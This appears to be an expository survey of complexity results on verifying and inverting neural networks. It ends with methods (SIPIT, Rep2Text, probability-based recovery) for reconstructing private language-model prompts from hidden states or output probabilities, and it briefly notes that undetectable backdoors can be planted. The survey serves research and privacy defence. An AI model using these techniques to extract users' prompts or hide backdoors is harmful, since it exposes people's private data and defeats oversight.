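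Limiting precision instead of length makes the problem decidable, because the encoder can still read arbitrarily long inputs but can't distinguish enough of them. Sälzer and colleagues consider encoders that use a fixed number of bits and whose position codes repeat after a while. If such an encoder accepts an input of more than exponential length, parts of that input can be removed without changing the answer. So an encoder that accepts any input accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position codes, the problem remains decidable but is NEXPTIME-hard.

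The problem is probably easier for state space models with fixed precision. For models whose gate rescales each number in the hidden vector separately, Alsmann and Lange prove that it is complete for *PSPACE*, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can choose the input one symbol at a time and discard the earlier symbols, because the hidden vectors contain everything about them that affects the rest of the computation. This method doesn't work for encoders, because they can refer back to the whole input.

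Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is also undecidable for some graph neural networks, which process points and the links between them in graphs of any size. With fixed precision, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, according to *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025).

Rounding affects the difficulty of verifying feedforward networks less than some authors have suggested. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) argued that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks with rounded numbers, and therefore harder than for networks with exact ones. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) showed that verification remains NP-complete if the network already uses a fixed number format. The PSPACE result allows conditions on individual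 bits of the input and output, and the question specifies the number of bits separately. A short question can therefore specify a million bits, just as it can set a large length limit by writing it in ordinary digits.

Rounding still matters in practice. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2021) found that proofs about a network with exact arithmetic can fail when the same network runs on a real computer, which rounds numbers.

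### The halting problem with a time limit

The *bounded halting problem* is to decide, given a program M and a number t, whether some input makes M accept within t steps. The problem is NP-complete when t is written in unary and undecidable when there is no limit on steps, and these are two versions of the same result. With t in unary, it is in NP because anyone can check a suitable input by running M for t steps.

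Deciding whether a program accepts any input within a given time limit is also NP-hard, almost by definition. Every problem in NP has a program that checks proposed evidence in polynomial time. Writing an instance of the problem into the checker's code reduces it to deciding whether the resulting program accepts any evidence within its time limit.

A finite network can represent the same question. In t steps, a Turing machine can reach only about t memory cells, so a table with t rows of about t cells can describe the entire run. Each entry depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above, and a small circuit can compute it. About t² copies of this circuit compute the whole table, or roughly a million copies for 1,000 steps. Replacing the gates with ReLU units turns them into a feedforward network that outputs 1 exactly when M accepts. A fast inversion algorithm could therefore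 solve the bounded halting problem, which proves that inversion is NP-hard without mentioning 3-SAT. (Real-valued inputs need the same precautions as before.)

In this sense, the NP-hardness of inversion is the time-bounded counterpart of the halting problem's undecidability. If the time limit t is written in ordinary digits, the bounded problem is NEXPTIME-complete, as is the problem for transformer encoders with a length limit.

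The halting problem is undecidable even if we know the input, but the bounded problem is then easy, because we can run the program for t steps. The difficulty of the bounded problem comes entirely from having to find the input. This is one reason the bounded result depends on an unproved assumption. Turing's style of argument proves that no algorithm solves the halting problem. A version with time limits proves that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NEXPTIME-complete problem, but nobody has adapted the argument to prove that P ≠ NP.

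### Decidable can still mean hopeless

A language model with 50,000 possible tokens and inputs of 1,000 positions has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible inputs. Any question about which outputs it gives for these inputs is decidable, because running the model on every input would answer it. But if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested 10²⁰ inputs per second since the Big Bang, they would have tested only about 10¹¹⁸. Knowing that a question is decidable therefore doesn't tell us whether we can answer it in practice.

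Undecidability also doesn't make every instance difficult. If a three-token input produces the required output, even a crude search will find it soon. And for any particular model, the question "Can it ever produce this output?" is trivially decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, though we may not know which.

### Is a deployed language model finite or unbounded?

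A language model on its own is finite. It has fixed weights and numerical precision, and it can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time, its *context window*. Alsmann and Lange describe bounded context length as "a common assumption in deployed language models". To write a text, the model repeatedly predicts the next token and adds it to its input. Even if it could go on forever by dropping the oldest tokens, there are only finitely many possible windows, so one would eventually recur. If the model always picks the likeliest token, the text would repeat itself from then on. An algorithm could therefore in principle decide whether the model ever writes a certain word by running it until the text repeats.

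If a model can use tools to save and reread files, or to write and run programs, no algorithm can answer every question about what it will do. For example, we can tell it to run the program M and delete a certain file once M stops. Whether the system will ever delete the file then depends on whether M stops, which no algorithm can determine in general. The model's context window is still finite, but the files provide memory outside it. Even without tools, transformers that write text can in theory imitate any Turing machine if they have unlimited precision. Sälzer and colleagues left them out of their study because earlier work had already shown this.

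Every disk is finite, so even a model with tools must eventually repeat itself. The same is true of any laptop, and computer scientists still describe laptops as unbounded machines. A one-terabyte disk has 2 to the power 8 trillion possible contents, and knowing that the computer must repeat itself after that many steps doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

The unbounded description is therefore better for an agent that works for days with files and programs, and the finite one for a single reply without tools. If an operator stops the agent after a certain number of steps, the question of what it might do becomes decidable, but answering it may still take far too much computation. Recovering a prompt from the numbers that the model computed from it is a finite problem because the context window limits the prompt's length, so the obstacles are the computation required and missing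 information, not undecidability.

The following table lists the complexity of deciding whether some input leads to a required output.

| Network | Assumptions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, ReLU | exact numbers | NP-complete |
| Feedforward, ReLU | fixed number format | NP-complete |
| Feedforward, ReLU | conditions on single bits, number of bits specified separately | PSPACE-hard |
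| Feedforward with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU | exact numbers | decidable if and only if Tarski's exponential problem is |
| Feedforward, ReLU or sigmoid | small error allowed | NP-complete |
| Recurrent | any length, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | any length, hardmax, unlimited or logarithmic precision | undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | length limit in unary | NP-complete |
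| Transformer encoder | length limit in ordinary digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder | any length, fixed precision, repeating position codes | in NEXPTIME |
| Transformer encoder | any length, fixed precision, arbitrary position codes | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| State space model | any length, unlimited or logarithmic precision | undecidable |
| State space model | length limit in unary | NP-complete |
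| State space model with a separate gate for each number | any length, fixed precision | PSPACE-complete |
| Graph neural network | fixed precision | PSPACE-complete |

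## Do the worst-case results apply to networks that were actually trained?

Every entry in the table above describes the worst case. Different fast algorithms may fail on different networks, and perhaps nobody would train any of those networks.

A claim about typical networks needs a definition of which networks and inputs are typical. For example, one can draw the weights and the input at random and calculate how often an algorithm recovers the input from the output. This calculation is manageable when the random weights are independent. But training makes every weight depend on the data and on the other weights, and nobody has described the resulting weights precisely enough to prove a comparable theorem about trained networks in general. The evidence about trained networks is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from random networks, hard networks with a little noise added, and networks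 designed to be hard.

### Wide layers supply enough equations

*Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* contains both the NP-hardness proof and a fast method for inverting a large class of random networks. The method suits *generators*, which turn a short list of numbers (a code) into something larger, such as an image, and whose layers usually get wider towards the output. An observer who knows the weights and the exact output works backwards one layer at a time.

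Each positive output gives the observer a linear equation in the layer's inputs, while a zero gives only an inequality. If the layer has k inputs, k independent equations are enough to determine them. When the weights are independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, each unit has a positive output with probability ½, so a layer with 2.1k units supplies 1.05k equations on average. The observer solves these to find the previous layer's output, then repeats the process until they reach the code.

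Lei and colleagues prove that this recovers the exact code with high probability if every layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially with k, but slowly when the layers barely meet this condition. The proof then gives an upper bound of e^(−0.0024k) per layer, which is below 1 per cent for 2,000 inputs but 95 per cent for 20. If the layer is five times as wide as its input, the upper bound for 20 inputs is about 1 in 66 million.

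The guarantee holds for a code chosen without regard to the weights. The published lemma states that such a layer is injective, a stronger claim that is false for a layer only 2.1 times as wide as its input. For any k − 1 of the layer's units, some non-zero input gives all of them a weighted sum of zero, and either this input or its negative turns on at most half of the remaining units, about 0.55k. A tiny change to the input then switches off the chosen k − 1 units, which leaves too few equations to determine the input. Such inputs always exist, but a random input is unlikely to be one. The theorem still holds because each hidden vector depends only on the weights of earlier layers and so has no special relation to the next layer's weights.

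In experiments on random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs, Lei and colleagues compared their method with *gradient descent*, which starts from a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. They ran 200 trials for each number of inputs and counted a trial as a success if the error in the code was at most 0.1 per cent. Their method succeeded in every trial with up to 109 inputs, while gradient descent failed in every trial with 60 or more. The figure of 109 fits the theory, since about 125 of the 250 hidden units are on for a typical input.

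Lei and colleagues also trained a small generator of handwritten digits, with 20 inputs, 60 hidden units and 784 outputs, one per pixel. The theorem doesn't cover its weights, but the method still recovered the inputs accurately most of the time, even from noisy images. Gradient descent usually got stuck at a wrong answer. They kept the hidden layer small because only about 70 to 100 pixels in an image of a digit are non-zero, so the last layer supplies only 70 to 100 equations, which is enough for 60 hidden units but not for 200. A trained layer can be many times wider than its input and still supply too few equations if most of its outputs are zero.

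Noise can matter more in deeper networks. For d layers, the error in the code has been proven to be at most (2/c)ᵈ times the error in the output, where c depends on the weights. If c were 1, ten layers could multiply the error by up to 1,024. In the two-layer experiments, the error in the code grew roughly in proportion to the noise.

Gradient-based methods can also invert shallow, widening networks with random Gaussian weights in polynomial time if the output is exact, according to proofs that Duman Keles and Hegde cite. One such analysis, according to Lei and colleagues, requires each layer to widen by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Later work replaces the assumption of random weights with conditions that Duman Keles and Hegde describe as hard to check.

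Engineers can also choose units that are easier to invert. A *leaky* ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a constant such as 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero, so its output always determines its input. A layer of leaky units then needs only as many independent equations as it has inputs, and every unit supplies one. But this helps only if the layers don't get narrower. If L is the leaky ReLU with constant 0.1, then

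ReLU(z) = (L(z) + 0.1 · L(−z)) / 0.99,

so leaky networks can imitate all the networks in the NP-hardness proof, whose last layer adds many numbers together.

Classifiers typically get narrower from input to output. If the first layer has 100 units and reads an image of 784 pixels, it supplies at most 100 equations for 784 unknowns. Working backwards layer by layer therefore cannot identify the image, even if every later layer is easy to undo.

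### Does a little noise make hard networks easy?

The networks in the hardness proofs have weights such as exactly −1 or ½. *Smoothed analysis* can test whether the difficulty depends on these exact values. It takes the worst instance an adversary can choose, adds a little random noise to every number in it, and averages the running time over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed this approach to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice despite being slow in the worst case.

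For neural networks the outcome is less encouraging. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that for some networks with only one hidden layer, no algorithm for verifying randomly perturbed versions is always correct and takes polynomial time on average. The perturbation adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and constant, then rounds the results and limits them to between −2 and 2. The noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, while the original weights lie between −1 and 1. The theorem assumes, as most theorists believe, that NP is not contained in *BPP*, the class of problems for which some polynomial-time randomised algorithm is right with probability at least two-thirds on every instance.

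An ordinary reduction from 3-SAT would not survive the noise, because a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one may differ by a single false clause, while small errors in thousands of weights add up. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's theorem, as *MixCon* does. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than nine-tenths of the clauses. Each clause becomes four ReLU units. If its literals have the values p, q and r, these units contribute

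⅔ · [ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(r − ½)] − ReLU((p + q + r − 1)/3).

This equals ⅓ if at least one of the literals is true, and 0 if none is. At p = q = r = ½ it is −1/6, so the halfway point is no longer a loophole. More generally, rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the network's output, so the maximum output is one-third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

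With 6,000 clauses, the maximum is 2,000 for a satisfiable formula and at most 1,800 for the others. Verification means checking whether the output always stays at or below 1,900, so the noise would have to shift the output by at least 100 to change the answer. By Soltanalian's bound, the noise in all the weights and constants together shifts it by at most about 52 on average. Because the individual errors are independent, the probability that they shift the output enough to change the answer is at most e^(−750). An algorithm that could quickly verify the noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem about formulas.

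Soltanalian also calculated how much noise a network could tolerate as it grew 128-fold. The tolerable level stayed at about 0.0011 if the gap between the two cases grew with the network, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 if the gap remained a single clause.

However, the original network still comes from a logical formula, and noise of 0.0005 leaves that formula largely intact. In the theorem of Lei and colleagues, the weights are purely random. A trained network is neither built from a formula nor purely random. The tasks also differ, since verification here concerns one number that sums up the whole network, while Lei and colleagues assume that the observer sees every output of a wide final layer. Soltanalian makes no prediction about trained networks but notes that fast verification may be possible if training leaves a comfortable margin between the network's outputs and the threshold.

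### Functions that are hard to invert on almost every output

An encryption method would be useless if only a few messages were hard to decrypt, so cryptographers need functions that are hard to invert in the typical case. A function f is *one-way* if it is easy to compute but every polynomial-time algorithm, given only f(x) for a random input x, has a negligible chance of finding x or any other input with the same output. "Negligible" means that, as the input length n grows, the chance eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

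Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though multiplying two large random primes is a well-known candidate. If they do exist, then P ≠ NP. The converse is unknown, since P and NP could differ even if every function were easy to invert on most of its outputs.

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, show that a ReLU network of polynomial size can represent any one-way function. Such a network can use the logic gates described earlier, with the same protection against fractional inputs as in the NP-hardness proof. So if one-way functions exist, some families of networks are hard to invert on almost every output produced by a random input, even for someone who knows all the weights. These networks needn't be deep, because many candidate one-way functions have constant-depth circuits.

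The worst-case results may not need carefully chosen weights either. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, study a single layer with random weights. (They call the weights data and the inputs weights, but the function is the same.) Every input is +1 or −1. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs +1 if the sum lies between 0 and δ, −1 if it lies between δ and 2δ, and so on, alternating. The observer therefore gets one bit per unit instead of an equation, so the method of Lei and colleagues doesn't work.

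Benedetti and colleagues ask how hard it is to find a *collision*, two different inputs with the same output. Finding one is no harder than finding a second input that gives the same output as a given first input, because those two inputs form a collision. Collisions must exist if there are fewer possible outputs than inputs. For suitable values of δ, they conjecture that no efficient algorithm finds collisions between inputs that differ in many places, and they propose to rule out the remaining collisions with an error-correcting code.

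Their main evidence that the problem is hard is that the collisions form clusters with gaps between them. Where such gaps exist, *stable* algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the weights change slightly, provably fail. These include the best known methods for several similar problems. Two attacks they tried also stopped working, even before the predicted gaps appeared. But gaps are not conclusive evidence of hardness, because systems of linear equations can have them too, and Gaussian elimination solves those systems quickly.

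### Inverting a network that computes MD5

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that asked people to work out what a neural network does, given all its weights. The network outputs 0 for almost every text, including the firm's example, "vegetable dog". Its designer set the weights by hand, and Jane Street wasn't sure at the time that anyone could solve the puzzle.

Alex could read the target from the last two layers. For each of 16 whole numbers v between 0 and 255, they compute

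ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2 · ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1),

where t is a fixed whole number. The result is 1 if v = t and 0 for every other whole number. Adding the 16 results and subtracting 15 gives 1 only if they all match. The remaining task was to find a text for which the earlier layers produce these 16 numbers.

Alex first translated the network into an integer program, a set of linear conditions with a whole-number variable for each ReLU that records whether it is on. The solver ran without finishing. He then looked for parts of the network to remove. In about 1,500 layers, 80 per cent of the nodes only copied a number to the next layer. He merged these nodes, removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative number, and combined units that had identical inputs. This reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

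Next, Alex worked through the layers to calculate the largest value each node could have. Many nodes could only be 0 or 1, so he turned the problem into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The NP-hardness proof goes in the opposite direction, turning formulas into networks. After a day, the solver had reduced the formula from 200,000 variables to 20,000, but then it stalled.

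Alex concluded that the designer must have built the network around a function that resists this kind of search. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a *hash function*, which scrambles a text into a short string of bits. He compared the network's hidden values with the outputs of common hash functions and found that they matched MD5, which produces 128 bits.

Finding a text with a particular 128-bit hash by random guessing would take about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, attempts. Cryptographers have known how to construct pairs of texts with the same MD5 hash since 2004, but the best published method for finding a text with a given hash still takes about 2¹²³ steps. Alex also discovered that the network computed MD5 incorrectly for texts longer than 32 characters. He spent two days investigating whether he could use this error, but it was an unintended bug and did not help.

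The answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space, as several hints had suggested. Alex had already tried every pair from a list of the 10,000 most common words, but the right pair was in a longer list.

Ten thousand words make 100 million pairs, and a hundred thousand words make 10 billion. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can test the larger number in ten seconds, while 2¹²⁸ attempts would take it about 10²² years. The same method would have been hopeless if the answer had been 20 random characters. Anyone who can list the likely inputs can run the network forwards on each one, however hard the function is to invert. The definition of a one-way function assumes random inputs, so it doesn't rule this out.

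Prior knowledge can also make up for missing information. The puzzle network accepts texts of up to 55 characters, and there are far more such texts than 128-bit hashes, so many texts must share the required hash. But if the answer is known to be one of 10 billion pairs of words, the chance that any wrong pair has this hash is only about 3 in 10²⁹, so a pair that matches is almost certainly the intended answer.

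### When knowing the likely inputs is not enough

A list of likely inputs helps only if it is short enough to search. For images, the prior knowledge is usually a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from images that can generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. It can produce likely images one at a time, but it can't list them all.

People also use these models to fill in missing parts of an image, sharpen a blurred one or reconstruct a medical scan. Ideally, they would use *posterior sampling*, which means drawing at random from all the images that could have produced the available data, with more probable images drawn more often. Gupta and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, then for some kinds of data generating new examples is fast but posterior sampling takes longer than polynomial time.

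The proof is based on examples that each consist of a random string s followed by f(s), where f is a one-way function. It is easy to generate an example by choosing s and computing f(s), but someone who sees only the second half must invert f to fill in the first.

Gupta and colleagues must also show that a small network can do the denoising. At moderate levels of noise, many different strings s could have produced the same noisy example, so the right correction may be hard to compute. They solve this by encoding each bit of f(s) as a random number on a fine grid, with the bit determining whether the grid is shifted by half a step. With steps of 0.1, one value of the bit gives numbers such as 0.3 and 0.4, and the other gives numbers such as 0.35 and 0.45. The network then never has to invert f. Moderate noise blurs the grid so thoroughly that the network can ignore f, and when there is little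 noise, the network can read s from the first half of the example and compute f(s).

Generating complete examples until one matches the observed part still works in principle, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of observed values. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, no general method can be much faster.

Yet people use approximate posterior sampling every day, and the results seem decent. Gupta and colleagues say any explanation for this must rely on properties of the data, because their own examples are artificial, but they don't identify which properties would be enough.

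### Can training produce a one-way function?

A small network that computes a function may exist without training ever finding it. Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods*, prove this for a simple function from number theory. Suppose we repeatedly add a number a, subtracting a prime p whenever the total reaches p or more. With p = 11 and a = 2, the totals are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 1, 3 and so on. The total first equals 3 after seven additions, so the *discrete logarithm* of 3 is 7. In this setting the discrete logarithm is easy to calculate, and a compact network can determine whether it is odd or even.

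Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error falls fastest. Takhanov and colleagues show that for large p the gradient is almost the same for nearly every a, so it contains almost no information about which function the network should learn. They conclude that gradient-based training will probably fail unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of digits of p, no matter how large or elaborate the network is. In experiments, they trained a network with 1,000 units in each hidden layer on 3,500 examples and tested it on another 1,500. Its chances of success fell as p grew.

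This result concerns the backward direction, the logarithm, which is hard to compute in the groups that cryptographers use, although the forward direction is easy. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer on one such forward operation, raising a number to a power and taking the remainder after division by another number. Accuracy rose suddenly for several related divisors at once, which suggests that the network had learned some shared arithmetic. But recovering the exponent is hard only when the numbers are very large, because with small numbers anyone can try every exponent. Learning this operation therefore doesn't by itself produce a one-way function.

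Someone can also hide a cryptographic function in a network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* cites a proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

It is an open question whether ordinary training on images, sound or text ever produces a network that is hard to invert on most of its outputs. The trained digit generator of Lei and colleagues was mostly easy to invert, but it had only 60 hidden units. The examples built by Gupta and colleagues suggest how a network that is hard to invert might arise. If the training data contained pairs (s, f(s)), a diffusion model that fitted them well enough would have to compute f. Gupta and colleagues cite proofs that a polynomial number of examples is enough for the best-fitting network to be accurate.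 These proofs don't show that gradient descent would find that network, and the result of Takhanov and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would.

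## Can a prompt be recovered from what a language model computes?

A *prompt* is the text that someone gives a language model, and it may contain a medical history or a company's plans. Whether an observer can recover it depends mostly on what information they have. An observer who knows the weights and has the hidden states for every position of a short prompt can recover it exactly, in about half a minute for a small model. An observer who has only a one-word reply usually can't recover the prompt.

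Most language models are *decoder-only* transformers, in which each position can take information only from itself and earlier positions, unlike in encoders. For a ten-token prompt, every layer computes ten hidden vectors, and the third depends only on the first three tokens. The model predicts the next token from the last position's vector in the final layer.

### Different prompts, different vectors

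Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last position. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite list, so there are only finitely many prompts up to any given length. These prompts can all give different vectors even though the layers contain operations that lose information about real-valued inputs.

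The function x₁ + wx₂, where w is a weight, shows why this matters. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the function loses information whatever w is, since (w, 0) and (0, 1) both give w. If the inputs must be whole numbers from 0 to 9, the result depends on w. With w = 0.5, (1, 0) and (0, 2) both give 1, but with w = √2, no two inputs give the same output. Two inputs can give the same output only if w is one of a finite list of fractions, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being on that list.

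The proof for language models extends this idea to billions of weights. For two different prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last vectors when the model's weights are θ. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. If the model uses smooth units, h is *analytic*, meaning it equals a power series near every point, as polynomials, eˣ and tanh do. An analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of *measure zero*, which has no volume, like a line in a plane.

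The last step is to show that h isn't zero everywhere, which requires only one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last vectors. If the prompts differ in their last token, some choice of weights makes the last vector the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. If they differ earlier, some choice makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Either way the last vectors are different, so the set of weights for which the two prompts collide has measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero. Training starts from random weights, so the probability of any collision at the start is zero.

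Training could still cause collisions if it moved a whole region of starting weights into the collision set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent doesn't do this. Apart from exceptional weights, which again have measure zero, a gradient step may stretch or bend a small region but can't flatten it to measure zero. With a single weight θ and the error θ²/2, for example, a step of size ½ halves θ, so only a weight that was already 0 ends up at 0. A step of size 1 would send every weight to 0, and infinitely many steps of size ½ would do the same in the limit. The theorem excludes both cases, since it covers any finite number of steps with sizes strictly between 0 and 1.

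The theorem is about probability, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular model is injective. Deciding whether a given network is injective is co-NP-complete even for a single ReLU layer.

### Collision tests and exceptions

Two vectors can differ by too little for a computer to distinguish them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances in real models, using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in models from the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families and in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories-33M. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

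They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary allows 34 billion pairs of tokens for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give only about 13 billion pairs in total. Even 343 billion is a tiny share of all possible pairs of prompts, so the tests add little to the theorem's claim that collisions are exceptional. They do show that the vectors of ordinary prompts are far enough apart to distinguish in practice.

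The theorem has exceptions. If someone sets the weights by hand so that two tokens have the same vector, prompts that differ only in those tokens collide. The proof also doesn't cover units that aren't smooth, such as ReLU. Suppose two tokens are represented by independent random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Tanh keeps them apart unless they are equal, but ReLU turns both into 0 a quarter of the time. A transformer with ReLU units may still be injective, since it has other paths for the information. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the units in modern language models are all analytic.

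*Quantisation*, which means storing numbers with only a few bits, is another exception. Its effect depends on which numbers are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between the vectors of different prompts rose from 1.27 to 2.28 with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which can still compute different vectors for different prompts. Rounding the hidden vectors, however, merges any that are close enough together. Von Strauss (2025) did this to Llama 3 and Qwen models in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* and found a small number of collisions at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers, but none at 8 bits.

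Von Strauss also extends the proof to idealised versions of other training methods, including Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. The extension doesn't cover clipping large gradients or updating the weights in low precision, which are both common practices, and no proof yet covers an entire ordinary training run.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Injectivity means that the prompt is unique, but an observer still has to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues find it with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden vectors for every position in one layer. An observer might get these vectors from a leaked cache, or from a system that splits a model across several computers and sends the vectors between them.

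Suppose the prompt is "Call my doctor" and each word is one token. The observer has three vectors, h₁, h₂ and h₃.

1. Run the model on single tokens until the result matches h₁. The token that matches is "Call".
2. Run it on "Call a", "Call the", "Call my" and so on until the second vector matches h₂. The second token is "my".
3. Keep "Call my" and try every third token until the vector matches h₃.

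With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a ten-token prompt takes at most 502,570 checks. Trying whole prompts could take 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷.

SIPIT usually needs far fewer checks because it uses the gradient to choose which tokens to test. It treats the unknown token's vector as adjustable, changes it to bring the model's result closer to the observed one, and tests tokens near the adjusted vector. Nikolaou and colleagues tried it with GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, ten of them random strings of tokens. SIPIT recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 65 minutes. An earlier gradient-based method, which adjusts the whole prompt at once, took even longer and recovered none of the prompts.

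The method also finds the right token when the observed vectors contain some error, as long as the error is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors for two competing tokens. On versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts, each ten tokens long, after testing about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each position, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

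### Why this doesn't contradict NP-hardness

SIPIT is fast because the hidden states let the observer check each token separately. The vector at position 3 depends only on the first three tokens, so the observer can confirm the third token without knowing the fourth. The search is like opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. A ten-digit lock of this kind takes at most 100 attempts, but without the clicks it could take 10 billion.

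The networks in the NP-hardness proof are like the second lock. They count the false clauses, and an observer can't use this total to confirm one variable's value before choosing the others. Inversion would be easy for these networks too if the observer had a separate output for the first variable, another for the first two, and so on, with each output depending only on those variables and identifying the newest one.

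Injectivity also keeps the search fast. If two tokens matched at some position, the search would have to follow both, and repeated ties could produce exponentially many branches. Injectivity allows at most one match per position, so the search never has more than one branch to follow. If no token matches at some position, no prompt produces the given vectors, so with exact arithmetic SIPIT also solves the decision problem for this kind of output.

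### A slower search of the same kind

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) inverted GPT-2 Small with a method that tests tokens less often. For each position, they adjusted a vector for up to a fixed number of steps, and only then tested the real tokens nearest to it. With limits of 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, they recovered 66.9 per cent of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With limits of 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 prompts.

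They attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates. The extra steps must have helped too, since 2,000 steps with only 2,000 candidates recovered about 84 per cent. On a shared set of 100 prompts, their two settings recovered 73 and 96 per cent and took 18 to 31 seconds per token. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token.

Most of the slower method's mistakes involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose vectors lie close to many others. The method almost always recovered names, technical terms and digits, which have more distinctive vectors. An observer who doesn't know the original text can still check a recovered prompt by running it through the model. The total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts, but for incorrect ones it was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that hidden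 states are as sensitive as the text itself, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection rules should apply to both.

### When only the final vector is available

The injectivity theorem is about the last position's vector, so in principle this vector alone identifies the prompt. But SIPIT can't recover the prompt from it alone, because it needs the earlier vectors to check the earlier tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. Until someone finds one, this case is like the network that multiplies two primes, where the output determines the input but doesn't provide a practical way to compute it.

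A trained network can recover part of the text. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that converts a model's last vector into input for a second language model, which then generates the text. This method recovered roughly half of the tokens in 16-token passages based on Wikipedia. The share fell for longer passages, though the recovered text kept much of the meaning.

On a real computer, some very long prompts must share the same last vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible vectors, and the model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. The theorem avoids this limit by assuming exact real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. An observer who has the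 vectors for every position doesn't face the same limit, because each extra token adds another vector.

An observer can still use the last vector to test guesses reliably. If they know all of a short prompt except one token, such as the name of a disease, they can find it by running GPT-2 at most 50,257 times, once for each token in its vocabulary. Two unknown tokens could take 2.5 billion runs, and three could take over 100 trillion.

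### Next-token probabilities

A language model turns its last vector, h, into a probability for every possible next token. It computes a score wᵢ · h for each token i, where wᵢ is a list of weights for that token, and applies softmax to the scores. Some companies let customers see some of these probabilities.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show that the probabilities contain almost everything that h does. Softmax divides every result by the same total, which cancels when we compare two tokens:

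log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h.

Each comparison is a linear equation in h. An observer who knows the weights can solve for h using as many independent equations as h has numbers. Without the weights, the observer can still recover h up to a fixed linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces 100,277 probabilities to about 4,600 numbers.

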